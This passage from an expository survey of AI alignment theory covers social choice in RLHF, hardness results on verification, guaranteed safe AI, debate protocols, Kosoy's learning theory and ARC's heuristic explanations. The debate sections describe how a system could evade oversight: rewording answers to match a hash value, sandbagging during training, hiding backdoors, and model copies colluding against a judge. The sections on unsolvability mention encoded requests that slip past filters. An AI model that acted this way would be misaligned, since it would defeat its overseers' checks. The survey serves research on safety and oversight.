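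Distortion measures the possible damage. It is the highest average value that any policy could achieve, divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case consistent with the votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang analysed raters who value responses between 0 and 1 and choose according to a Bradley–Terry model. Let $\eta$ measure how reliably a rater picks the better response. When $\eta$ is large, they found:

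| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| RLHF without the penalty | At least about $\eta$, and at most a constant times $\eta^2$ |
| Nash learning | At most about $\eta/2$ |
| Any method that uses one comparison per rater | At least about $\eta/2$ |

Nash learning is therefore as good as possible by this measure. The bounds get worse as raters become more reliable, because people who almost always choose the better response reveal little about how much better it is.

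If each rater makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one evenly split between two groups with strong preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough, under certain conditions, to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. Developers could then pursue almost any goal, including prioritizing the worst-off. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

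### Representing minorities

If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, Nash learning gives that answer every time, and so does RLHF without the penalty. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that the probability of giving each response should be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. They also propose limiting how much a group can raise its favourite's chances by lying about its preferences, with a stricter limit for smaller groups. They prove that RLHF and Nash learning fail both conditions.

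Picking a random person and giving their favourite response satisfies both conditions, but pairwise data don't show how many raters like each response best. If half the raters rank three responses ABC and half CBA, every pairwise vote is a tie. The same is true if half rank them BAC and half CAB, yet half the raters like A best in the first case and nobody does in the second. Kim and colleagues work out which shares of first choices are consistent with the data and choose a policy close to them. Their method satisfies weaker versions of both conditions, and developers can adjust it to favour the Condorcet winner more.

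Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look directly at what a model does for each person. As in linear social choice, each person $n$ has weights $\theta_n$ on a list of features. For a choice $z$ between two responses, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between their features, and let $p_z$ be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is the average

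$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z (p_z - \tfrac{1}{2})\big],$$

which records how much more of each feature the model delivers than random choice would. Person $n$'s benefit is just $\theta_n \cdot \psi$. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the one with the highest total benefit is a linear optimisation problem. A guarantee that nobody's benefit falls below some floor simply cuts off part of the shape.

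In RLHF, if the mix of choices is the same in training and in use, a model that follows its fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities has the same impact as one that asks a random rater each time. When raters make no errors, nobody gains by lying to such a model. A's supporters gained by ranking C above B in the earlier example because the developers trained the language model to give only the highest-scoring response. If the model follows the fitted probabilities instead, the lie makes it give C more often in place of B, which A's supporters don't want. However, asking a random rater ignores how much people care. In the worst case, a majority with weak preferences can do enormous harm to a minority with strong ones.

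Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The worst case did not arise, and choosing like a random rater lost only a limited part of the best possible total benefit. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, some people did worse than under random choice, whether the model used RLHF, chose like a random rater or even maximised total benefit. Harm floors protected these people but lowered the average benefit, mostly because a few people's preferences were hard to accommodate without reducing the benefit to others. These results depend on 15 features chosen to be easy to interpret, which may leave out things people care about.

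### What is left to decide

The same 60/40 split leads to different responses under different rules.

| Rule | Response |
|---|---|
| RLHF on all the raters' labels, strongly optimised | B |
| RLHF on the majority's label for each pair | A |
| Nash learning | A |
| Asking a random rater for a favourite | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Highest average value | A or B, depending on how strongly people feel |

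This mathematics has proved far more tractable than most of MIRI's problems. The questions are well defined, and within about three years researchers identified the voting rule implicit in RLHF, found where it breaks common axioms, and designed alternatives that computers can run. Some of the remaining problems are technical. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, caution that RLHF and voting are different problems, so researchers should take care when applying results about one to the other. A reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who never rated anything, and even one that meets every axiom may produce a language model that doesn't. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list 18 open problems, including how to check that a learned voting rule has the properties its designers intended.

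No theorem determines which row of the table is right. Someone must decide whether a large majority with mild preferences should outweigh a small minority with strong ones, how much harm to an individual is acceptable, and who gets to be a rater. Companies already make these decisions when they hire raters and clean their data, whether or not they see them as ethical choices.

Developers can avoid some of these decisions by training a model to suit each user, although this may reinforce people's existing views. Personalisation works best when an answer affects only the person who asked. A hospital can't personalise kidney allocation, because a kidney that goes to one patient is not available to another.

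## Whether safety can be proved or checked

Even if people agreed on what an AI system should do, they would still need to know whether a particular system does it. Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a proof could cover every possible input. Several recent papers claim that computer science rules out such proofs. Most of the theorems behind these claims are sound, but they concern a harder task than the one a designer faces.

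### Properties that no program can decide

In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no program can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for every program. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never outputs the password" is a non-trivial behavioural property. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is easy to check, but it is not behavioural because it concerns the code.

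The proof shows that a checker for such a property would also solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved impossible. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever outputs the password. Take any program $M$ and any input $w$, and write a new program that works in two steps:

1. Run $M$ on $w$ and ignore the result.
2. If $M$ stops, output the password.

The new program outputs the password exactly when $M$ stops on $w$. Checking the new program would then determine whether $M$ stops on $w$, so the checker can't exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial behavioural property. A program that runs forever without output either has the property or lacks it, and step 2 only needs to run some program of the opposite kind.

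Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this argument to superintelligence in a 2021 peer-reviewed article. In their version, step 2 harms people. A program that could always tell whether another program would harm people could solve the halting problem, so no monitor can reliably stop every harmful program in time and let every harmless one run.

The argument is correct, but it applies only to a monitor that must classify every program correctly. A monitor that can leave some programs undecided could approve only those it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would be useful as long as it approved at least one program that people wanted to run.

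### Finite networks

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle try every case, and the difficulty is how long that would take.

The simplest neural networks consist of layers of units. In a common design, called ReLU, each unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range makes such a network produce a forbidden output. The problem is therefore NP-hard, although a bad input is easy to recognise once found. One way to search is to fix which units are on and which are off, which makes the network linear and lets a computer solve the rest efficiently. But 300 units have up to $2^{300}$ on–off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

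Although the problem is intractable in the worst case, Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of networks with 300 units, which came from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. These networks were manageable because the method had to consider both cases for only a small share of the units.

Language models use a more complex design, the transformer, in which "attention" lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. In a peer-reviewed 2026 conference paper, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin studied simplified transformers in which each attention step picks exactly one position, whereas real models blend information from many. They proved that verifying even simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the transformer's size. This is worse than NP-completeness, because mathematicians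 have proved, not just conjectured, that EXPSPACE-complete problems have no efficient solution.

This result covers texts of any length. If a designer limits the length to what the model can read at once, a bad text is again easy to recognise once someone finds it, so the problem is in the same easier class as Katz's.

### Three claims that alignment is unverifiable

Three preprints apply these ideas to alignment. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete for systems flexible enough to compute any logical formula. The proof turns a formula into a policy that is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. A coNP problem is an NP problem with the yes and no answers swapped. One bad input is enough to prove a system unsafe, but nobody knows whether every safe system has a similarly short proof of safety. Yao's theorem is therefore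 close to Katz's result with the answers swapped.

Yao adds that the problem stays hard if people tolerate a few errors, but this result requires a tolerance below the smallest possible non-zero error rate, which allows no errors at all. If the inputs are 100 bits long, the smallest non-zero error rate is $2^{-100}$, far below the one in a billion that Yao thinks society will demand of high-impact systems. Three billion random tests without a failure would establish, with about 95% confidence, that a system's error rate is below one in a billion, provided the tests resembled real use.

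Yao anticipates this reply and argues that a capable system with bad goals would look for the rare situations in which it could do harm, so random tests would be poor evidence of how it behaves in use. That is a good reason to distrust testing, but it doesn't make a proof harder to find.

Another of Yao's theorems states that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen policy has zero probability of being safe. Yao's own simulation suggests otherwise, since it found 186 policies out of 50,000 random ones (0.372%) whose probability of causing harm was below the chosen threshold of 1%.

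According to *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), deciding whether a system has any given non-trivial alignment property over its full range of inputs is NP-hard for simple layered networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Agarwal derives the NP-hardness result from earlier work on verifying neural networks. Agarwal also uses learning theory to argue that no finite set of observations can generally certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited.

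*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most sweeping claims. This preprint responds to a peer-reviewed article by Melo and colleagues (2025), who propose restricting AI to machines that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a checker can then verify any one finite system, though perhaps very slowly. But a system that rewrites itself might take many forms, and by Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950), no program can decide whether an arbitrary statement holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita also uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for a broad class of self-modifications, no program can always tell whether the next one will preserve safety.

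Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding a second AI as a supervisor can't solve this problem. If the supervisor is weaker than the system it checks, it will miss some bad behaviour. If it is equally general, nobody can certify it either, and a third AI supervising the second would have the same problem.

This leaves out proof checkers, which are very simple programs that can check proofs about far more complicated ones, because something else has to find the proofs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a design in which an AI must attach a proof of safety to each action, and objects that the AI couldn't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. That would make the AI less useful, but no less safe. The design is close to Fallenstein and Soares's two-part agent, so it runs into the same Löbian obstacle when it has to approve a successor, even if the designers choose the system and everything it is allowed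 to do.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any checker that sees a system's outputs on only finitely many inputs can miss a violation. If the checker tests inputs 0 to 1,000, the system can pass and still behave badly on input 1,001. This is a limitation of testing, but the theorem doesn't apply to a checker that reads the code.

### Choosing a system that is easy to verify

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program, but a designer needs only one program and a proof that covers all its inputs. Similarly, mathematicians prove new theorems all the time, even though no method can decide every mathematical statement.

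Software engineers already take advantage of this difference. In 2009, the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, published a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of its code do what their specification requires. They kept the code small and wrote it with the proof in mind. Their proof would hold even if most other operating systems were impossible to verify.

This answers the claim that computability theory makes safe AI impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone can build an AI system that is both verifiable and highly capable. Training produces a neural network's workings and selects them for performance, not ease of proof. A developer might have to give up a great deal of capability to make a system easy to verify. No theorem establishes how much, because the hardness results concern the systems in a class that are hardest to verify, not the easiest.

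### Guaranteed safe AI

The seL4 proof shows that code meets a specification of what it should do. For an AI system that acts in the world, people also need to know what effects its outputs will have. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI as an approach to this problem.

One approach to proving that an AI system is safe has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it fails.

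An insulin pump is a simple example. The world model would be a set of equations describing the range of ways a patient's blood sugar could respond to a dose. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would prove that the pump's controller meets this limit for every response in the range.

A proof checker protects against a faulty proof, even one from an untrusted AI, but not against a faulty world model. If the model's equations leave out the effect of alcohol, the proof remains valid, but the pump may still harm a patient who drinks. Großmann objects that a sufficiently accurate world model is a strong assumption, especially in open and changing environments. A system that advises millions of people would need a model of how they respond to the advice.

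Designers can partly address this by making the model allow for uncertainty. If they aren't sure how patients respond to alcohol, they can include every plausible response and require the controller to be safe for all of them. But the more responses they include, the less the controller is allowed to do, and this still doesn't protect against an effect that nobody thought of. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore most promising where the relevant science is good and the system's actions are limited, and it offers much less for a general assistant.

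Dalrymple tried to put the idea into practice as director of the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The plan was for AI systems to help experts build the world models and proofs.

### How much people would have to communicate

Writing the specification is also difficult, because people have to convey what they want in a very large number of situations. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) works out how much communication this takes even when everyone is rational and willing to cooperate.

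In Nayebi's model, $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, discuss $M$ objectives. Each objective gives a number between 0 and 1 to each of up to $D$ possible states of a task. The agents agree on an objective when, with probability greater than $1-\delta$, their estimates of its value differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For two agents and one objective, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

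$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The first term arises because the agents start with different beliefs about which states are likely. They take turns announcing their current estimates. While they disagree, some announcement will eventually surprise one of them, who can then rule out some states. After a number of surprises proportional to $D$, their beliefs are consistent with a common prior, meaning that both could have started from the same probabilities. How much longer they need then depends only on the required precision.

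Agents that start with a common prior need far fewer messages to agree. Scott Aaronson showed that two such agents need on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, however many states there are. For example, a task that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, then, ignoring constant factors, the agents need about a thousand messages with a common prior and up to a billion without one.

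The general upper bound is

$$O\!\left(MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right).$$

This shows that one particular method is slow when there are many states, but a better method might exist. The evidence for an unavoidable cost comes from a lower bound. For some sets of objectives, Nayebi argues, any method needs at least on the order of

$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication. $D$ does not appear in this bound. What matters is the number of objectives, which could be so large that no amount of intelligence would make agreement practical.

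The $N^2$ in this bound looks too high. In the proof's example, each agent holds a private number and all of them must estimate the total. The proof adds up the bits that every pair must exchange, as if no message could serve two pairs. But the agents could pass a running total down a line and then pass the answer back, which takes only about $2N$ short messages. The dependence on $M$ is more convincing, though it assumes unrelated objectives, so that agreement on one reveals nothing about the next. Human values overlap a great deal. Someone who knows that a person hates being lied to can guess much of what she thinks about fraud and flattery.

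Nayebi also finds that agents with limited computing power and noisy messages can still reach agreement with high probability, but the resources they need grow exponentially with the number of states, agents and tasks. The peer-reviewed version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), concludes that when a task has very many states, a limited number of samples will miss some rare, high-loss ones, which makes some reward hacking, the exploitation of an imperfect proxy, inevitable.

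These results are a reason to narrow the goal rather than abandon it. Agreement is easier to reach when there are few objectives and the agents start with similar beliefs. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already share many of our beliefs. Nayebi recommends concentrating human oversight on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous, rather than trying to cover all states evenly. Nayebi's corrigible agent is similarly limited, with five objectives instead of the whole of human values.

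### A weak judge and two strong debaters

People may also be able to check a system's answers one at a time, without proving anything about the system itself, but some answers are too complicated for a person to judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge. Training rewards the debater that the judge finds more truthful and useful.

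Chess shows why this might work. A judge who knows only the rules can't search the whole tree of moves to check a claim that White can force a win from a given position. But if two perfect players play on from that position, one defending the claim and the other attacking it, the judge only has to watch a single game.

The same idea works for a long calculation. Suppose one debater claims that a million-step calculation gives 7, and the other disagrees. The first debater states the intermediate result at the halfway point. If the answer is wrong, at least one half of the calculation must contain an error, and the second debater points to that half. They then divide it in the same way. After 20 rounds, a single step remains, which the judge can check by hand and which will be false if and only if the first debater has lied.

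A judge limited to polynomial time can verify answers to problems in NP by checking a single written proof. A debate between perfect players extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Letting the judge cross-examine the debaters extends the range further, to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

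These results require perfect players, but real debaters have limited computing power. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. Nayebi points out that this version works only when the reasoning can be written out at a manageable length and a person could in principle check it. It also assumes that the judge's answers are correct and unbiased.

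### Obfuscated arguments

In the example of the long calculation, the honest debater could always tell which half contained the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano pointed out in 2020 that this isn't always possible. A dishonest debater might present an argument with a thousand steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater may know which. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to point to the mistake. A judge who checks one step at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding the error.

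The judge can't reject an argument whenever the opponent claims that it contains a hidden error, because a dishonest opponent could make the same claim about any long, sound argument. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments, and it means that honesty may not be the winning strategy when the debaters' abilities are limited.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a solution called prover–estimator debate. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a person can answer.

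The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't reliably beat, which it can do without finding the hidden mistake. If the prover can't identify which of the thousand steps is wrong, it can't profit from an estimate that each step is 99.9% likely to be correct. Logical induction has a similar requirement, that efficient traders can't exploit the market's prices.

The method also needs a condition called stability, because small errors in those estimates can add up. If all thousand steps are certain, so is the conclusion, but if each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. The debate can't settle the question when such small changes in the estimates affect the conclusion this much. The theorem applies when the prover can give an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates, such as one supported by several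 independent pieces of evidence. Under this and other conditions, the prover's claims are correct most of the time once neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supports research on these questions through its Alignment Project. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the project's research agenda, calls debate one of the most promising ways to supervise systems whose work people can't judge directly. But AISI considers every existing version insufficient in some way, and much of the agenda lists what prover–estimator debate still lacks.

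Some of the gaps are computational. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover by some factor, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. AISI suspects exponential time is unavoidable in general and asks which natural assumptions would allow a faster algorithm. The prover must also estimate probabilities accurately to know which claim to pick.

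Other problems concern the evidence. An AI might offer ten arguments that look independent but all depend on the same source, which would make the judge overconfident. Human judges don't help much, because people tend to share the same biases. The theorem also assumes that everyone knows which parts of an argument are unstable, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. When debate can't establish an answer to a question, the theorem allows any output. AISI would like a weaker guarantee of honesty for such cases, so that the system at least gives its real best guess.

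Even a debate that reliably finds correct answers might leave a system room to cause harm. A request for research advice may have many equally good answers, and a system with bad intentions could pick the one that helps it later. One idea is to accept only answers whose text produces a particular hash value, a number calculated from the text by a fixed formula. This reduces the system's freedom to choose, but the system could reword its preferred answer until the number matched. A debater might also hold back its best answers during training so that training never reinforces them. A model might also contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. AISI asks when people can defend against a backdoor they can't detect.

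The agenda also covers ways to reason rigorously about networks without complete proofs. Most of its problems are precise enough for complexity theorists to work on now. No result so far shows that debate will work with human judges and trained models, because nobody knows how often real arguments meet the stability condition or whether training finds the strategies the theorems describe.

### Whether alignment is "not solvable"

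Großmann cites many of the hardness results in arguing that alignment is "not solvable", meaning that no one can generally build or certify a system that meets its target in every situation it may encounter. Großmann accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

Großmann admits that the hardness results describe the worst case, but replies that a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too. This is right about inputs, since a guarantee that leaves out the rare ones isn't much use. But the verification theorems describe the worst case over systems as well as inputs. A designer can choose one system that is easier to verify, and a proof for that system covers all its inputs even if other systems can't be verified.

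Großmann's other evidence is harder to answer. One example is a peer-reviewed 2026 paper by Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their models are special constructions, but the danger is that a user might write a harmful request in a code that the model can break and a weaker filter can't. Debate could help by giving the weak judge the assistance of a system as strong as the one under examination. However, that system would have to expose the other, and copies of the same model might cooperate with each other instead.

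Großmann also argues that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in ten million uses will fail a hundred times a day if people use it a billion times a day, and a single failure could spread if the system can copy itself. This is a serious problem for debate, because its best theorem guarantees correct answers only most of the time. It is less serious for guaranteed safe AI, which can aim for a much smaller probability of failure, but that approach needs a world model that Großmann doubts anyone can supply.

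Neither reply gives developers a general guarantee for the systems they now build, and Großmann is right to warn against delaying other safety measures until one exists. "Not solvable" is a stronger claim. It would require proof that every sufficiently capable system is unsafe or impossible to verify, and none of these theorems proves that.

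## Research agendas based on learning theory and on explaining trained networks

Because of these obstacles, some researchers have replaced the original problems with ones that are easier to state precisely. Vanessa Kosoy studies what a learning agent can be guaranteed to achieve in a world it can't fully model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, tries to predict what a neural network will do by analysing its weights instead of running it many times. John Wentworth, David Lorell and Alex Altair look for concepts and structures that any capable agent would share.

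### Regret, traps and passwords

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, in which researchers could prove that a particular design is aligned. She compares such a proof to one in cryptography, which reduces the question of security to whether certain assumptions hold but can't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

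She starts from AIXI, which does well on average over all computable environments. But we live in only one world, and a good average doesn't show that an agent does well there. Kosoy wants a guarantee for each environment the agent might face, and learning theorists usually state such guarantees in terms of regret. An agent's regret after $T$ steps in environment $\mu$ is the reward it missed by not knowing $\mu$ from the start:

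$$\text{Regret}_\mu(T) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\text{agent}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big].$$

Suppose one slot machine pays \$1 on 60% of pulls and another pays \$1 on 50%. An agent that tries each 1,000 times and then sticks with the better one earns about \$100 less than if it had played the better one from the start. Over a million pulls, that loss averages a hundredth of a cent per pull. A regret bound guarantees that the average loss shrinks towards zero in this way in every environment in a given set.

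No such bound is possible if the list contains traps, which are mistakes that an agent can't undo. Suppose that in one environment action A leads to a reward of 0 forever and action B to a reward of 1 forever, and in another the rewards are swapped. An agent that takes A with probability $q$ has a regret of $qT$ in the first environment and $(1-q)T$ in the second. One of these is at least $T/2$, so in that environment the average loss per step is at least $1/2$, however large $T$ is. Traps also make the average-case problem harder, because just approximating the best policy is then NP-hard, even with only a few deterministic hypotheses.

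Even without traps, when every mistake is reversible, a simple environment can take exponentially long to learn. Suppose a terminal gives a reward when someone types the right 20-bit password, and resets after a wrong one. The password takes only 20 bits to describe, and someone who knows it can enter it in about 20 keystrokes. But a learner has to try about half a million passwords on average.

Kosoy blames both difficulties on the usual definition of a guarantee, since no agent could do better in these examples. In 2019 she proved a regret bound for environments with traps by letting the agent hand some decisions to an adviser who never falls into a trap. Her proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. The guarantee also depends on the adviser already knowing which mistakes are fatal.

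### Planning for the worst member of a set

The standard regret bounds also don't cover the nonrealizable case, where the true environment is too complex to be among the agent's hypotheses. Reflective oracles let agents include each other in their hypotheses, but Kosoy objects that every agent has to use the same oracle, as if one designer had coordinated them.

In 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, which allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Suppose every second digit in a sequence is 0 and the others come from a process far too complicated to model. No distribution on an ordinary Bayesian's list is correct. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be the set of all distributions in which every second digit is 0, and the true one belongs to that set. For a set $C$, the agent chooses the policy that does best against the worst distribution in it:

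$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[U \mid \pi].$$

For example, suppose a delivery robot can take a short road, worth 10 units if open and 0 if blocked, or a long road, always worth 6. The robot's only information is that the chance of a blockage is between 10% and 50%.

| Chance of a blockage | Short road | Long road |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6 |
| 30% | 7 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| Worst case | 5 | 6 |

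The robot takes the long road, whereas a Bayesian who settled on a 30% chance would take the short one. If the robot later learns that the chance is at most 30%, the worst case for the short road rises to 7, so the robot switches to the short road.

The corresponding regret bound compares the agent with the best policy for the worst case, so here the robot only has to earn about 6 units per trip. If the true chance of a blockage is 10%, the robot could satisfy the bound while giving up 3 units on every trip. The guarantee improves if the robot also has a narrower hypothesis that contains the truth. Without one, it gives up reward in exchange for protection against the worst case it considers possible.

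When an agent updates on an observation, the worst case can change and make it abandon a plan that was best when it started. To avoid this, Kosoy and Appel's update rule keeps a record of what the plan would have earned if the observation had been different. An agent that follows this rule often acts as an updateless agent would, including in many versions of Newcomb's problem.

In 2025, Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for a general class of worst-case learning problems, including problems set in worlds with finitely many states. They didn't address how long an agent would take to compute its choices. This is solid progress on learning in a world that contains the learner, but the worlds it covers are far simpler than the one a real system would act in.

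### The proposed alignment protocol

Kosoy hopes to use this theory in a protocol she calls Physicalist Superimitation. Under the protocol, the system's hypotheses describe the universe and the computations that take place in it, whereas AIXI's hypotheses describe its own observations. Physicists similarly look for simple laws of particles or fields, since the equations for a person's retina would be much more complicated. The system looks for the agents whose choices led to its existence, works out what they value, and acts on those values.

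Inferring values from behaviour is ambiguous, as Armstrong and Mindermann described, because a woman who always chooses tea might secretly want coffee and choose badly every time. Kosoy proposes preferring a simple utility function by which the person does much better than random behaviour would. Suppose the woman chooses tea ten times in a row. If she values tea, a random chooser would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. If she values coffee or doesn't care, a random chooser always does at least as well, so those explanations score badly. The rule is sensible, but it assumes that people are better than random at getting what they want, and it would work poorly for the man who stays up watching videos and regrets it.

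The protocol remains a hypothesis. In the first version of the physicalist theory, an agent could not count an extra computation as bad, so it could not prefer that some suffering not happen. Later work has tried to remove this restriction. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that progress had been good for the hours people had put in, but that "we still have most of the work in front of us".

She also argues that every basic question about agency matters for alignment, because an AI system that lacks some aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity, and one that has an aspect nobody understands is probably misaligned. The second half of this argument assumes that designers can't make a system safe without understanding how it works, which people who rely on training and testing deny.

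### The presumption of independence

ARC starts with trained networks. Proofs about large networks are usually out of reach, so ARC looks for something weaker than a proof that would still explain a network's behaviour. In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed building on the presumption of independence, which means making an estimate as if two quantities were unrelated, then revising it if there turns out to be a reason to think otherwise.

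Number theorists use this method to estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near $n$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln n$. If the primality of $n$ and $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime with probability about $1/(\ln n)^2$, which gives about 6,250 pairs below a million. But $n$ and $n+2$ are either both odd or both even, so neither is a multiple of 2 half the time, while independence would give one quarter. Correcting for this doubles the estimate to about 12,500. Neither is a multiple of 3 one third of the time, while independence would give four ninths, which lowers the estimate to about 9,370. The same correction for every larger prime brings it to about 8,250.

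The true number is 8,169, so this estimate is only 1% too high, even though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. However, the first correction made the estimate worse, so finding some of the structure doesn't always help.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this might matter for safety. Suppose a program called a catastrophe detector reports a catastrophe only if an AI system's output meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. Someone who understands the system well enough to know that the conditions are independent can multiply the probabilities and get $10^{-18}$. Checking the conditions separately takes about three million samples, whereas finding a catastrophe by random sampling would take about $10^{18}$.

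The same example shows the weakness of heuristic estimates. If one hidden trigger causes all three conditions, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have ruled this out, but the accuracy of a heuristic estimate depends on how thoroughly researchers have searched for such structure.

In exchange, heuristic estimates can be more accurate than proofs. Researchers had earlier proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small network that finds the largest of several numbers. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a similar analysis that approximates the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

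### The no-coincidence conjecture

Looking for structure makes sense only if the structure exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has described a "no-coincidence principle", the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC turned this into a conjecture about circuits.

A reversible circuit maps each string of $3n$ bits to a string of $3n$ bits, and no two inputs give the same output. The circuit has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. When $n$ is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit about 1,000 of their outputs should also end in ten zeros. The chance that none do is roughly $e^{-1000}$, so a circuit with property $P$ very probably has it for a reason.

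The conjecture states that some efficient checker accepts every circuit with property $P$ when given a suitable short explanation, and rejects every explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. The checker may wrongly accept some unusual circuits that lack the property. If it had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would imply that every problem in coNP has short proofs, which most complexity theorists think is impossible. A disproof of the conjecture is unlikely soon, because it would also prove that NP and coNP differ.

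The conjecture is only that explanations exist. Using one on a trained network requires finding it. ARC hopes that an algorithm could build the explanation during training, using an amount of compute comparable to that of the training itself.

### Tests against sampling

Since 2025, ARC has measured its progress against random sampling. Its "matching sampling principle" says that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network's own list of weights, from which an estimator can predict the network's average output as well as sampling can. If the estimator has enough time to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, then

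$$(\text{estimate} - \text{true average})^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \times \text{variance of the output}.$$

To rule out explanations that just state the answer, ARC requires the estimator to perform well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its answer from the network's structure. Suppose a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0, but a hundred random inputs all give 1. A sampling estimator would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its prediction for only those hundred inputs, because its analysis gives no reason to expect that the others also give 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise conjecture.

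*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on simple layered networks with random weights. The method summarizes the numbers in each layer by their averages, how they vary together, and finer measures of how far they depart from a bell curve. It then calculates how the next layer changes that summary, without running any inputs through the network.

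For a network with $n$ units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach error $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues proved that, for polynomial activation functions, their best method takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than with sampling for the same amount of arithmetic in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

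The advantage grows for rare events. Using the same amount of compute as 5,695 random samples, the method estimated the probability of events rarer than one in 500,000 with a typical error below 30%. A random sample of that size would almost never include such an event.

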